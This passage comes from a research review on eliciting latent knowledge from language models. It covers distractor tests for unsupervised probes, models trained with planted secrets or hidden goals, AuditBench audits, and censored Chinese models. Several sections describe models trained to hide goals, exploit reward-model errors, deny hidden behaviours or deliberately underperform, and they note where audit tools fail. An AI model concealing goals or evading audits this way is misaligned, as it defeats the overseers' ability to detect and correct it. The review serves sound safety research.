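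These methods sometimes helped, but none was reliable. The PCA combinations did not resist toxicity on Civil Comments. They did resist political leaning on LIAR, possibly because it dominated only the first few of the many directions they used. Easy labels can rule out a feature only if it gives wrong answers to the easy questions. The statement "61 is larger than 74" has no obvious political leaning, so number comparisons may contain little information about whether a probe would follow political leaning. Easy questions that also contained the distractor would be more useful, but someone would have to know what the distractor was.

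### What a distractor test measures

Distractor tests change the questions but still score methods against gold labels. Canavan and colleagues do this for every method, and they also use the labels to set up the probes. This makes their negative results stronger, because the probes failed even with information that a real user would not have.

The most useful addition to an ordinary test is a second set of labels, for the distractor. If a method is right only half the time, the second set can show whether its answers were random or it was confidently predicting the distractor. A method can fail without tracking the distractor. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the test with Alice's stated opinion on the model Mistral-7B, most CCS probes did no better than chance on the reviewers' opinions, but Alice's opinions had influenced only a few of them.

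The results support one part of the suspicion about scoring against gold labels. CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting can all score well on ordinary maths problems, but they lose much of their accuracy when a professor's opinion competes with the truth. So some of their success on the usual benchmarks must come from the lack of anything that competes strongly with the truth.

It is less clear that scoring against gold labels favours human concepts over others. People recognise political leaning, toxicity and deference to professors, so each test shows only which of two human concepts a method finds. Canavan and colleagues say they are worried about salient features that humans cannot detect, but they tested only features that people chose and could label. If a method followed a feature that nobody had a name for, its accuracy would fall and the experimenters would have no second set of labels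 to help them find out why.

A human simulator could also pass, because someone who can do school maths would ignore the professor and check the two solutions, and someone who follows politics closely can recognise many false claims on either side. Laurito and colleagues likewise say that reducing distraction does not help distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

The tests also leave out some important methods. Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, which excludes the fine-tuned version of ICM and the weak-to-strong methods. For prompting, they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute, instead of ICM. ICM might do better on these data, but probably not because of its check for contradictions. If it labelled every maths solution according to the professor's opinion, the labels would never contradict each other, because the professor supports exactly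 one of the two solutions to each problem.

### Can a method be overfitted to distractors?

A team could design a method that ignores the distractors in a well-known test but remains vulnerable to others. Cluster-Norm, which Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024, may be an example. They built it in response to Farquhar and colleagues' experiments and tested it on the same kinds of distractors.

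Cluster-Norm changes how CCS and PCA prepare the activations. It first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. Every pair has one true and one false text, so the average should contain no information about which is true, but it does contain what the two texts share, such as the word "Banana". An algorithm then groups similar averages, ideally putting the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. Within each cluster, Cluster-Norm subtracts the average activation of the "positive" texts from each "positive" activation, and does the same for the "negative" texts.

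In the earlier example of a combined feature, all the "positive" texts in the "Banana" cluster have the value 0 and all the "negative" texts have the value 1. Subtracting each set's average within the cluster leaves 0 for both, so the distractor disappears. The reviewers' opinions remain because each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

Laurito and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B show that the method worked well on random words. The figures are percentage accuracies on the reviewers' opinions.

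| Distractor | Probe | Usual preparation | Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Laurito and colleagues also tested whether Cluster-Norm makes probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims, many of them designed around common misconceptions, a PCA probe was right 66 per cent of the time with a plain prompt and 79 per cent when the prompt began with instructions to take each claim literally and avoid popular myths. Cluster-Norm left both figures unchanged. There was no distractor for it to remove, and accuracy depended on what sort of answerer the prompt described.

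Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths problems with a professor's opinion. This is consistent with the method suiting the older distractors better than distractors in general, but a single test on a different model and a different task cannot establish that.

The design of the distractor may explain the difference. "Banana" and "Shed" divide the prompts into two groups that look different on the surface, as do Alice's two possible opinions. But the professor gives a different number for each maths problem, and the distractor depends on which of the two solutions contains that number. A clustering algorithm might easily group the problems by subject or length instead. If so, Cluster-Norm works only when the distractor is a simple, repeated feature of the text, and few people would have noticed this limit from the 2023 tests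 alone.

The 2026 datasets could have the same effect on the next generation of methods. Canavan and colleagues published their data and recommend that developers use them or build similar ones, but they warn that a method could pass these tests and still fail on real tasks with other problems. Nobody seems to have published results for a later method on these data yet, so there is no direct evidence of overfitting. A developer could make overfitting easier to detect by designing a method with some distractors and testing it on others. For instance, they could use punctuation and the professor's opinion during development and keep political leaning for the final test. This would show whether the method copes with distractors its developer had not used, but it would not test distractors that nobody had thought to include.

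## Can models with planted secrets serve as a better test?

Even when a distractor test shows that a method reported the wrong thing, it cannot show that the model knew the right one. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a secret into the model themselves. The secret is a fact, rule or goal that the model learns to use but also to withhold or contradict. For example, they might train a model to give advice that suits a female user, but to reply that it has no information about the user's gender when asked. A method that elicits what this model knows should return "female".

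Unlike an ordinary gold label, the experimenters' label then describes what the model knows. They can check it by testing whether the model's advice suits women far more often after the training than before. If it does, something in the model's weights must carry the information. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. But the experimenters still wrote the label themselves, and they use it to score methods and often to tune them.

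### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was an early test that turned the story of the vault and the camera into data, without planting a secret in a model. It uses short, generated Python programs in which a list, the vault, starts out containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then change the list, and the program prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. The robber might take the diamond and leave a rock that is just as hard, while the protector's code replaces the other two measurements with fixed values. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is still there when it is gone, which Roger and colleagues call a fake positive.

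A language model first learns to predict the measurements, including the misleading ones. The elicitation method then has to tell fake positives from programs in which the diamond is still there. It can learn from 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never make the measurements misleading, and from 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are fake positives. The measurements on the trusted programs are in effect correct labels, so the task is easy-to-hard generalization, not unsupervised elicitation. Roger and colleagues reserve the true labels for the untrusted programs to score methods and train a ceiling model.

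A method's score is how often it ranks a program with a diamond above a fake positive. A method that only predicted the measurements would get about half of these comparisons right, because the measurements look equally good in both groups. The score therefore separates a direct translator from a simulator of someone who sees only the measurements.

On most of their four datasets, Roger and colleagues found techniques that did better than simple baselines but fell short of the best possible performance. A low score is hard to interpret, because the model might predict the three measurements by tracking shine, hardness and text without representing whether the vault contains a diamond. A programmer who read the code carefully could also find the diamond, so a simulator of that programmer would pass.

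### Alice answers correctly and Bob makes mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues wanted more control over what the model knows, so in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) they fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice and a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he counts "45 + 12 = 67" as true and "45 + 12 = 57" as false. In another task, he treats a region's most populous city as its capital.

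The training changed the models' outputs but left the correct answers in their activations. A probe trained on correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts, almost the same as its 0.867 on Alice's. So when a method failed on Bob's prompts, Mallen and colleagues could be confident that it had missed something the model represented.

For the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

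| Probe | What it learned from | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with correct labels | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions, without labels | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions, without labels | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, without labels | 15% |
| PCA | All questions, without labels | 36% |

(CCS and PCA still needed labels to decide which end of the probe meant "true".)

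The last two rows are bad news for unsupervised elicitation. A method that needs no labels is attractive mainly because it can learn from questions nobody can answer, but here learning from those questions made it much worse. Mallen and colleagues also found that when they varied the wording of the questions for one model, the share of the gap that CCS closed fell from 67 per cent to slightly below zero, while the supervised probe's share fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

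CCS and PCA did have the advantage of being more predictable than supervised probes. If they worked well on Alice's easy questions, they nearly always worked well on Bob's hard ones, whereas supervised probes in the later layers sometimes learned to predict the model's output instead of the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method that, like CCS and PCA, tends to ignore the output.

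They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without correcting them. They recorded how probes in all the layers responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, although the detector had seen no examples of Bob's. It worked less well on tasks where the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that the detector was not just responding to his name. Even without corrections, such warnings would help the firm with the trading records decide which of the model's answers a lawyer should check.

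A user who knew about the names could get the correct answer without any probe by replacing "Bob" with "Alice". That doesn't help in the situation the experiment represents, where nobody knows what triggers the mistakes. The more serious limitation is that, although Mallen and colleagues planted the mistakes, the correct answers are sums, capitals and similar facts that people know. A method that predicts what an informed person would say could therefore pass the test.

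### Secrets that only the model has

An informed person cannot report a fact that exists only in the model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to play the party game Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without using it. The word never appeared in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

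Cywiński and colleagues tried to recover the words by prompting and by reading activations. One tool, the logit lens, converts the activations in a middle layer into the words the model would probably produce if the computation ended there. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The table shows the share of models whose word each method found in at least one of ten attempts.

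| Method | Reads activations | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | No | 0% |
| Trick questions written by another model | No | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, before the game | No | 15% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after three rounds | No | 70% |
| Showing the hints to another model | No | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | Yes | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 75% |
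| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | Yes | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 55% |

In the most successful method, another model read the hints and solved the riddle as a human player would, without looking for the first model's knowledge at all. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that was actively concealing a goal, so they do not put much weight on it. Still, it shows that a planted secret tests elicitation only if nobody can work it out from the model's ordinary output.

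None of these methods trained on the secret words, so in that sense they were unsupervised. But Cywiński and colleagues read the activations at layer 32 because they had found that the secret words often appeared there. They used the planted secrets to choose a layer, much as earlier researchers had used gold labels to choose one for CCS.

In October, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of hints in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by adding models with two other kinds of secret. One follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as "reply in Polish", without revealing it. The other has learned the user's gender from 500 examples of advice suited to that gender, and denies knowing it. To check that this model had learned the gender, they gave it questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. It did about as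 well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender. Without that information, the original model was at or near chance.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret. In the harder version of the test, the prompts were direct requests for the secret, and the model typically refused without giving any clue. With either of two prompting techniques, the auditor guessed the hidden instruction or the user's gender correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. One technique started the model's reply with words like "My secret is", and the other had the model write the user's next message. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, but less. They gave almost no help when applied to the original model's activations, which confirms that they were detecting the planted secrets.

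Almost no method recovered the Taboo word in this version, though asking for the word in another language improved the results. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model may not need to compute its secret to refuse a question. If so, the activations at that moment would not contain the secret for any tool to read. A probe on the trading model might fail for the same reason if the model refused to discuss the trades.

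Better tools have since narrowed the gap. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. It outperformed all the earlier activation-reading methods on the secret-keeping models, although it was trained on quite different tasks. The weaker results in the October tests may therefore reflect the limits of the tools available then more than what activations contain.

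The gender test comes closest to separating a direct translator from a human simulator. A person who read only "What's my gender?" and a refusal would have to guess, so a reporter that simulated this person would be right half the time. But the auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers, whereas the firm might not know which question to ask.

### Finding a hidden goal

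Auditors have a harder task when they don't know what kind of secret to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which score responses during training, and to conceal this goal. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The features of a sparse autoencoder helped teams identify the goal, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). The audit also introduced the technique of having a model write the user's next message, which needs no access to activations.

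Such an audit can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models. The agent questioned each model, used one additional tool and submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

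With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the target model then continued outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 points on those with the strongest training against confession.

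There are exceptions to the success of prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit in which prompting was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In their own tests, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation, and in 14 of 16 when it could use an activation oracle. (Two of the best prompting tools found it in 15.)

Knowing the secret in advance also lets experimenters recognise false confessions. One tool shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. A developer auditing a real model would have no answer key to show that the confessions were false.

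Scoring against planted behaviours can also mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama 3.3 already had, so an agent could report a real problem that nobody had planted and get no credit for it. Gold-anchored evaluation has the same weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues also used the planted behaviours to develop their tools, checking on 12 of the models whether each version's output pointed to the known behaviour.

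### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

A secret added in a short round of extra training might be easier to find than one that develops over the whole of a model's training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that, in 33 models of various sizes that had been given such training, comparing a model's activations with those of the original revealed what the extra training had been about. These traces were strong enough to mask those of the much broader training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

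In an earlier draft of their October paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models only on data about the secrets and examples of keeping them. This made reading activations unrealistically effective for the Taboo model, so part of the method's success in the draft came from how they had planted the secret. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

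The way the models were trained also made a large difference in *AuditBench*. The agent's average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from sample conversations and had then been trained more strictly not to confess to them.

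Some of that difference could arise because one kind of training makes a behaviour show up more often than another. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and, to control for frequency, adjusted them until each quirk appeared about equally often in all its versions. The tools for reading activations still found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others.

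Quirks were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues worked them into a stage of the model's original training. They were generally much harder to find in a second model that had learned the quirk by imitating the first model's responses. Otherwise, which training method made quirks easiest or hardest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the model. So researchers can't correct for the artificial setting by subtracting a fixed number of points from a score. These models had only about a billion parameters, and the quirks were habits more than withheld facts, so the size of the effect may differ for secrets like the user's gender.

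Better construction could answer part of this objection. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking whether a classifier can distinguish the written reasoning of a model with a planted secret from that of the original model; ideally, it would be right only half the time. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a useful test model should withhold only what its overseer would miss, keep withholding it under attempts at elicitation, and still have the knowledge. But a model with a planted secret can closely resemble the original and still differ from one that learned to withhold information on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models, and recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways.

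### Models that censor political topics

Some models withhold information even though no experimenter trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked about these topics, Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information.

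Casademunt and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts. Three techniques were especially effective. One had the model continue a plain text in which an "unbiased AI" was about to answer the question. Another put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions into the prompt, and the third fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Across ten responses per question, the fine-tuning raised the share of facts that the smaller model revealed from 26 to 73 per cent. The examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have known them already.

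The first two techniques also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. They required no labels for the censored questions except to choose settings, which Casademunt and colleagues did with ten extra questions. No technique removed all the false answers.

Having the model write the user's next message was one of the best techniques on the planted secrets, but on the censored models it produced less honest responses than ordinary questioning. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words, and the larger one usually wrote another censored answer. A ranking of methods on planted secrets may therefore not hold for a model whose developers trained it to withhold something for their own reasons.

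Simple prompting was again about as good as reading activations. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, it could judge whether the answer was false almost as well as an uncensored model could. Probes trained on unrelated examples did nearly as well on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. The probes took less compute, because the model did not have to write out a judgment.

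Some of the successful techniques may work by disrupting the censorship without identifying the truth. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversations unrelated to truthfulness also made the answers more honest, as did fine-tuning one of the models on a standard set of chatbot instructions. Disrupting censorship is useful if a model could state the answer but its training blocks it, though it would not necessarily help with a model that had never learned to express what it knows in words.

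The answer key for a natural secret is less certain than for a planted one. Casademunt and colleagues took facts from the responses of GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, kept those that appeared at least three times in 20 responses, and had another model verify them. The labels identify true facts, but not which of them each Qwen3 model knows. If a technique fails to bring out a fact, the model may never have learned it, a doubt that planted secrets were supposed to remove.

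### Can a planted secret test for unfamiliar concepts?

People have to choose which secret to plant, and so far they have chosen things they can easily name: a common noun, a gender, a political loyalty, a fondness for Italian food. The auditor's guess also has to be in words, so that a judge can compare it with the answer. Tests with planted secrets therefore favour methods that find human-salient concepts, at least as much as ordinary gold labels do.

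One reply is that Christiano and colleagues' narrow version of the latent-knowledge problem concerns only questions that people already understand. A test that uses familiar concepts is therefore suitable, provided that the model knows something about those concepts that people don't.

Experimenters could also randomly generate a rule too complicated to sum up in a phrase, train a model to rely on it, and test whether a probe recovers the rule's output. This would show whether a method depends on the concept having a name. The experimenters would still need a program that computes the rule, so they could not use this approach for anything they couldn't specify.

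The tests also differ in whether a method could pass by reporting what people believe. For each test, the table shows how the method or its developers used correct answers and whether a well-informed person could find the answer without eliciting it from the model.

| Test | Use of correct answers | Could an informed person find the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a Python list | Training, on simple programs | Yes, by reading the code |
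| Alice and Bob | Training the supervised probes, and choosing which end of a CCS or PCA probe means "true" | Yes |
| Taboo word | Choosing settings | From the hints, but not from a refusal |
| Encoded instruction | Choosing settings | Yes, by decoding it |
| User's gender | Choosing settings | Not from a refusal |
| *AuditBench* | Developing the tools | Only if the behaviour shows in the model's responses |
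| Censored topics | Choosing settings | Yes, from uncensored sources |

Where the last column is "yes", a high score shows that a method can recover the secret despite a model's misleading output, but a simulator of an informed person might score just as high. The gender and Taboo models avoid this problem when the auditor sees only a refusal. They cover the part of the hard case in which a model contains a fact that its overseers don't know but would understand at once if told.

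The hard case also includes knowledge that a method would have to translate into human concepts. A user's gender needs no translation, because the model learned it as a human concept. If the trading model had learned from an email that the trades were illegal, and training had taught it not to say so, a method's success on planted secrets would be some reason to trust its answer about the trades. That success would be a much weaker reason if the model had instead detected the crime through a pattern in the prices that no lawyer or trader had described.

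## Did the yardstick change what researchers tried?

Scoring against gold labels may have led researchers to drop ideas that would have worked better on questions nobody can answer. No published work appears to argue this about unsupervised elicitation as a whole, so the evidence has to come from what researchers built, how they judged it and how they reacted to each other's results.

### How narrowing would work

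Suppose a researcher builds two probes (the numbers here are invented). On ordinary maths problems, probe A is right 90 per cent of the time and probe B 75 per cent. When the prompt adds the opinion of a professor who is right only half the time, A drops to 55 per cent and B to 72. A researcher who runs only the ordinary test publishes A and abandons B. Other researchers have the same labels, so they can easily compare their methods with A, and they try to beat it by a point or two. After a few rounds, every published method might be a variant of A.

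The surviving methods would tend to pick up salient, familiar concepts, because most benchmark labels record such concepts. This could happen without anyone intending it, but only if researchers chose which methods to pursue by their scores against gold labels, and if methods like B existed.

Researchers often present closeness to gold labels as an achievement. Wen and colleagues begin their summary of results by reporting that ICM matches training on golden labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a filter that learns which of a weak teacher's labels a strong student should trust. Its main result is that students trained on the labels the filter keeps do about as well as those trained on the correct answers, and sometimes better. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* starts from the observation that ICM and several other methods have matched fine-tuning on ground-truth labels, and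 develops a theory of why, so in this case the scores helped determine which methods seemed to need a theory.

Labels have guided smaller design choices too. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tried other quantities for CCS to minimise, and noted that CCS probes learn without labels but are evaluated with them. According to Farquhar and colleagues, these changes improved the method's accuracy even though the probes' scores clustered around 0.5. Such probes are hardly ever confident, and the original argument for expecting CCS to find the truth relied partly on confidence. Accuracy on gold labels was therefore a reason to keep a change that this argument did not support. This resembles the choice between A and B on a smaller scale, since it concerns versions of one method.

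If the same thing happened to whole lines of research, we should find that researchers seldom ran tests on which the leading methods might do badly, and that new methods resembled those that had scored well before. Most importantly, when truth is not the most salient feature in the data, some of the abandoned methods should do better than the ones researchers kept.

### A tally of 14 papers

The table below is this reference's own small, non-random tally of elicitation papers. Two of them have not come up yet. *MechELK* (2026) describes a tool that locates knowledge in a model's activations and then tries to verify it. Its accuracy score is the share of questions on which the elicited answer matches the ground truth. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on models instructed to lie about facts they know, and on 13 models trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it.

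The column on human belief shows whether a method could have scored well by reporting what a well-informed person who couldn't see inside the model would say.

| Paper | Year | Method | Labels used for scoring | Truth separated from human belief? | Secret planted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | 2022 | CCS | Mixed, including sentiment and common sense | No | No |
| Roger and colleagues | 2023 | Detecting measurement tampering | Verified | Only from misleading measurements | No |
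| Burns and colleagues | 2023 | Weak-to-strong training | Mixed, including human preferences | Only from a weak model's answers | No |
| Farquhar and colleagues | 2023 | CCS, PCA and k-means | Mixed, including sentiment and topics | Only from a character's opinion | No |
| Mallen and colleagues | 2023 | Supervised and unsupervised probes | Verified | Only from a character's mistakes | Yes, as mistakes |
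| Laurito and colleagues | 2024 | Cluster-Norm | Mixed, including sentiment | Only from a character's opinion | No |
| Wen and colleagues | 2025 | ICM | Verified and consensus | Partly, through misconceptions and author gender | No |
| Cywiński and colleagues | 2025 | Prompts and activation tools | The planted secret | Yes, when the model only refuses | Yes |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | 2026 | Bootstrapping with consistency | Verified and consensus | Partly, on the same data as ICM | No |
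| Canavan and colleagues | 2026 | Prompts and probes | Mixed, including maths and toxicity | Only from competing features, such as a professor's opinion | No |
| Casademunt and colleagues | 2026 | Prompts, fine-tuning and probes | Facts that another model checked | No | No, but the developers trained the models to censor |
| *MechELK* | 2026 | Activation tool | Verified | Partly, through misconceptions | Yes, as mistakes |
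| *Trust Functions* | 2026 | Filtering weak labels | Ground truth on knowledge, maths and chess | Only from a weak teacher's answers | No |
| *Did you lie?* | 2026 | Lie detectors | Whether the model lied | For hidden behaviours, but not for known facts | Yes |

All 14 papers compare a method's output with answers the experimenters had. We would expect this if scoring against gold labels had narrowed the search, but we would also expect it under almost any other account, because researchers can't measure accuracy without an answer key.

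The later papers are more informative. Every paper in the table after the original work on CCS includes something that competes with the truth, such as a character's opinion, a weak model's errors or a habit of censorship. Researchers who cared only about high scores would have had little reason to add these. But the competitor is usually a particular character or a weak model. Only two papers include a test that a simulator of a well-informed outsider would clearly fail, and both tests use planted secrets or behaviours.

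The counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole, since many of these papers are in the table because they discuss the weaknesses of earlier tests. Routine applications of CCS or ICM would probably all have "No" in the belief column.

Researchers can also tune their methods to planted secrets. *Did you lie?* recommends its models partly because they support "hill-climbing on detector design", which means repeatedly changing a detector and keeping the changes that raise its score. Developers who did this for long enough might select detectors suited to planted behaviours, just as earlier researchers may have selected probes suited to maths problems.

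### Critics and alternatives

CCS had critics almost immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues list several earlier ones. In December 2022, the month the CCS paper appeared, Huben suggested that a model able to play many roles might contain many features resembling truth. In March 2023, Fabien Roger built several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy. In May, Emmons concluded from the small gap between CCS and PCA in the original results that the contrast pairs probably accounted for most of CCS's performance. The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. The distractor tests followed in December, a year after CCS.

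Researchers criticized CCS even though it scored well against gold labels. Some of their objections appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss unfinished work without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it. Pressure to publish high scores may have had less effect there than in a field with only journals and conferences.

Rewards alone do not easily explain Roger's record. After criticizing CCS, he led the work on measurement tampering. He then co-authored the ICM paper in June 2025 and the stress tests that Canavan and colleagues published in February 2026. Wen and colleagues had already included the poem task, which they designed to defeat ICM, in the ICM paper.

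One researcher's record can't show that others were unaffected. The critics also changed the tests more than the methods. To improve the methods, Canavan and colleagues tried combining existing techniques. They mentioned more sophisticated consistency properties as another hope but did not study them. So a weaker version of the narrowing claim could still be true: researchers became more critical of their results but kept searching for coherent or prominent features.

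*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tests for whether human oversight carries over to areas where performance is hard to measure, and included CCS among the methods. The researchers still used labels to help decide which parts of a model to examine. For another method, they kept the 48 attention heads (components that move information between words) that best predicted the training labels.

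The Alignment Research Center treated one plausible counterexample as enough to reject a method, whatever its benchmark score. Its researchers went on to work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. In the vault example, the predictor normally shows a diamond on camera because it represents a diamond in the room. If it shows the same picture because it represents a thief holding up a photograph, the detector should raise an alarm, but it doesn't have to explain the difference.

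This requires an account of the normal reason. The Center hoped to supply it with heuristic arguments, which explain why a model behaves as it does but are less strict than proofs and can change with new information. This work started from the case where gold labels fail, and its researchers judged ideas mainly by whether they survived counterexamples. Mallen and colleagues tested a related detector on their quirky models.

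The hard case has also shaped a more recent training proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which starts from the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator. During training, the model sees examples of evaluators ranging from poor to good, with an indication of how good each one is. At deployment, the user asks for behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will use its latent knowledge to work out what such an evaluator would want, but it might only imitate a person more careful than any in its training examples.

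These projects are evidence against the claim that gold labels stopped researchers from considering anything else. They do not show how much more of this work researchers would have done under a different yardstick. Some researchers can do theoretical work while most choose work that is scored on benchmarks.

### Other reasons for the same pattern

Researchers might have ended up with methods that find salient features even if they had scored them differently. If Farquhar and colleagues are right that other features will keep satisfying any consistency conditions researchers add, methods like B may not exist, or may work on only a few kinds of distractor.

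Farquhar and colleagues also found that the answers of CCS and PCA agreed more often than those of independent methods with the same accuracy would. CCS was meant to use a special property of truth, whereas PCA looks only for variation. Since researchers tried a different approach and still got similar results, the agreement fits the identification problem better than it fits narrowing, though someone who believes in narrowing could read it as the field rediscovering one kind of method.

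Models may also have had little to reveal beyond what people know. If so, a method that excelled at recovering superhuman knowledge would have looked no better than an ordinary one on any test. Models guessed bloggers' gender better than human annotators did, which is some evidence against this possibility, though the annotators were not specialists. Planted secrets avoid the problem by giving the model information that the auditor doesn't have.

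Researchers chose gold labels because labelled data was cheap. Gold labels could still have narrowed the search, since a yardstick chosen for convenience can influence what researchers build. But the low cost of labelled data makes it less likely that journals and conferences pushed reluctant researchers toward gold labels.

The researchers' goals are a stronger rival explanation. Wen and colleagues say that pretrained models already represent "important human concepts", such as mathematical correctness and helpfulness, and that they want to bring these out. They also wanted to train a useful chatbot. A method that finds familiar concepts suits that purpose, and it is sensible to test such a method on familiar concepts. Their goals may therefore have determined how they scored methods, rather than the reverse.

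### What happened when other fields used human categories

Researchers in other fields have scored unsupervised methods against human labels for much longer. The closest precedent is clustering, which groups similar objects without using labels. Developers often test clustering algorithms by checking how well the clusters match the classes in data that someone has already classified.

In *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings*, Färber, Günnemann and colleagues (2010) objected that scoring against labels can penalise an algorithm for finding something real. If the labels record the shapes of some objects, an algorithm that sorts them perfectly by colour gets a low score. They found almost 30 meaningful groups in a well-known collection of handwritten digits that has only ten labels. For example, some people start a 9 at the upper right and others lower down, and an algorithm that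 separates the two loses points for splitting a class.

They found similar cases in a collection of photographs of 1,000 objects. An algorithm that compared colours put 46 front views of three similar packets of baking mix into one cluster and 66 side and back views into another. Both clusters make sense and are easy to describe, but each packet has its own class label.

Färber and colleagues come closer to the narrowing claim than anything in the elicitation literature. They conjecture that judging algorithms only by class labels is a flaw in how researchers design them, and that the design "may be strongly biased in the wrong direction". Their examples support the first claim much better than the second, because they show good clusters with low scores but don't identify any algorithm that someone abandoned because of a low score.

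Their survey contains evidence against narrowing. By 2010, researchers had developed methods for finding several different groupings of the same data, including one that looked for a grouping unlike the known classes. Scoring against ordinary labels would have penalised such methods, so some of their developers inspected the clusters by hand. But one paper on combining clusterings still tested its methods on class labels, even though it cited an earlier observation that classes and clusters can differ.

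Dropping the labels would not necessarily have helped. Färber and colleagues point out that researchers can also score clusters by a property such as compactness, but an algorithm designed to maximise that property will generally score best. Scoring elicitation methods by coherence would likewise favour ICM, which searches for coherence, over methods that do not.

Färber and colleagues recommended giving each dataset several sets of labels and adding more whenever someone discovers a new meaningful grouping. The political statements that Canavan and colleagues used, which have two sets of labels, are a small example. Färber and colleagues did not resolve how to score a cluster that none of the label sets covers. Scoring it fairly would require already understanding the data completely.

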